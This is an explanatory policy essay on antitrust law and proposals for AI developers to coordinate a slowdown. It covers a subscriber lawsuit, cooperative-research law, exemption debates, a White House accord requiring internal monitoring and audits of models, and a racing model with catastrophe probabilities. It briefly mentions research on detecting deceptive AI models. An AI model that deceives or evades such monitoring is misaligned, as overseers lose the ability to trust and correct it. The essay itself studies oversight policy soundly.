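American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in Northern California.

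The users argue that this exchange was an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Four named plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The phrase "pace the frontier" is central to their complaint (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also presents the case as a defence of safety, which he thinks "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies would endanger.

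To win, the plaintiffs must show an agreement. Companies don't break the law merely by acting alike or saying similar things in public. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible. Four chief executives endorsed one proposal on the same day, which is better evidence than most plaintiffs have at this stage, but agreeing that a slowdown would be good is not a promise to carry one out. The plaintiffs must also connect the agreement to a loss. No ruling in the case has been reported.

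If there was an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that defendants may argue that a restriction improves competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies would need to argue that a slowdown improves the product, for example by making it reliable enough to use, and not just that racing is dangerous.

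The companies may jointly ask for a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected competitors who petition the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Huamani notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption. The legal danger lies in agreeing privately to restrain themselves, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times the damages.

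### What existing law allows

Joint safety research is much easier to defend. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Companies that notify the government of a venture in time are also liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. Three developers could therefore set up a joint laboratory to study deceptive models with little antitrust risk.

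The same act gives almost no protection to a pacing agreement. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, except where this is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results from misuse. It therefore excludes a promise by each developer to do less capability research of its own. The act protects organisations that set standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

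Two other routes involve the government. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and participating companies get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It might also cover an AI pacing agreement, but only if the president were willing to sponsor one.

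Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. This is probably right for testing, incident reports and shared research, but the argument is less reassuring for an agreement to slow down.

### Proposals for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

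The response has been hostile. The Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", meaning trying to protect their position from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust protection.

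Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption, but for different reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about it in November. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, ideally with quick answers to companies that ask for a review. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another thought that agencies have neither the power nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and cited the engineers' case. A third opposed an exemption because they thought the government should regulate frontier AI directly.

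The suspicion that a coordinated slowdown would protect the leader from competition has some basis. If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays ahead and the followers lose their chance to overtake it. Developers that can agree on the pace of research might also agree on prices. Gan thinks the law can reasonably treat limits on research differently from agreements on price or output, but adds that the model does not prove an exemption would be harmless. A waiver that covered only the exchange of safety information would be easier to defend but would do much less to slow the race.

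### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, for example in relation to cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
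2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes could itself raise antitrust concerns.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. According to its text, turning the steps into law later "may make sense." Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

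Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much computing power to use for research. The accord doesn't change how much a month's head start is worth to a developer, so the hurdle for delay stays at 8.3%. Audits may still make development safer by leading developers to spend more on safety, though in the model faster racing undoes part of the gain. The model does not measure how well auditors and board committees do their jobs, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

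Neither making the four layers compulsory nor adding a voluntary promise to go slower would change the conclusion about speed. If all three developers promised to follow the pace of the best common rule, one more month of delay at that pace would reduce the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, far too little to persuade a developer to keep its promise when breaking it could win the prize. If one developer kept its promise alone, the others would slow down somewhat, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% under a binding rule for all three.

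A binding limit on research would still need inspectors, because a developer that secretly exceeded it would gain a head start over rivals that obeyed.

### Changing the reward or limiting the speed

The table puts several measures side by side, using Gan's baseline of three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change, or the accord without extra safety work | 75% |
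| One developer slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 54% |
| Prize share halved | 49% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 44% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

The last figure depends on developers cutting capability research to 0.06% of their computing power during a takeoff of almost six years. No government is likely to order that soon. The rule with a 12-month limit is a fairer comparison. Under it, developers spend 7.7% of their computing power on capability research, and the result is only slightly better than halving the prize share.

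Changing the reward could in principle do as much as a moderate speed limit, but intellectual property law controls too little of the reward. To halve the prize share, a government would have to take away two thirds of the winner's prize. Suppose patents supplied a tenth of that prize, a high estimate given how little frontier developers rely on them. Abolishing patents would then lower the prize share from 0.5 to 0.47 and the hurdle from 8.3% to 7.9%. A tax could apply to the other nine tenths, including profits from secrecy, customers and computing power.

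Intellectual property changes are in one respect easier to administer than a speed limit, because patent offices and courts already exist, while a speed limit requires officials to measure research inside companies that have strong reasons to hide it. A speed limit also delays useful products. Gan's comparison leaves out what customers lose while they wait, which is the loss the subscribers are suing over. It also leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the companies, which would count in favour of going slower.

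### Rivals abroad

An American speed limit would not bind developers in China. If only American developers slowed down, the United States could lose its lead, and the riskiest work might happen abroad. The Trump administration wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones, and this objection probably matters more in Washington than any doubt about the models. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so the 6% figure depends on the assumption that the rule covers every relevant developer.

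A country with a lead can accept some delay and still stay ahead. But a common rule that delayed US developers by 12 months would use up half to all of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. As the lead shrank, those developers would have more reason to press for an end to the rule, and to hurry once it ended.

Most of the other proposals face the same objection, that they would not restrain foreign developers. An American tax would reduce the prize for American developers but not for Chinese ones. A country that refused to grant patents on training methods would not stop developers abroad from using them. Sharing safety methods is the main exception, because everyone would be safer if a foreign developer learned how to detect deception in its models. The United States could gain from giving such methods away, as long as they did not also make foreign models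 much more capable.
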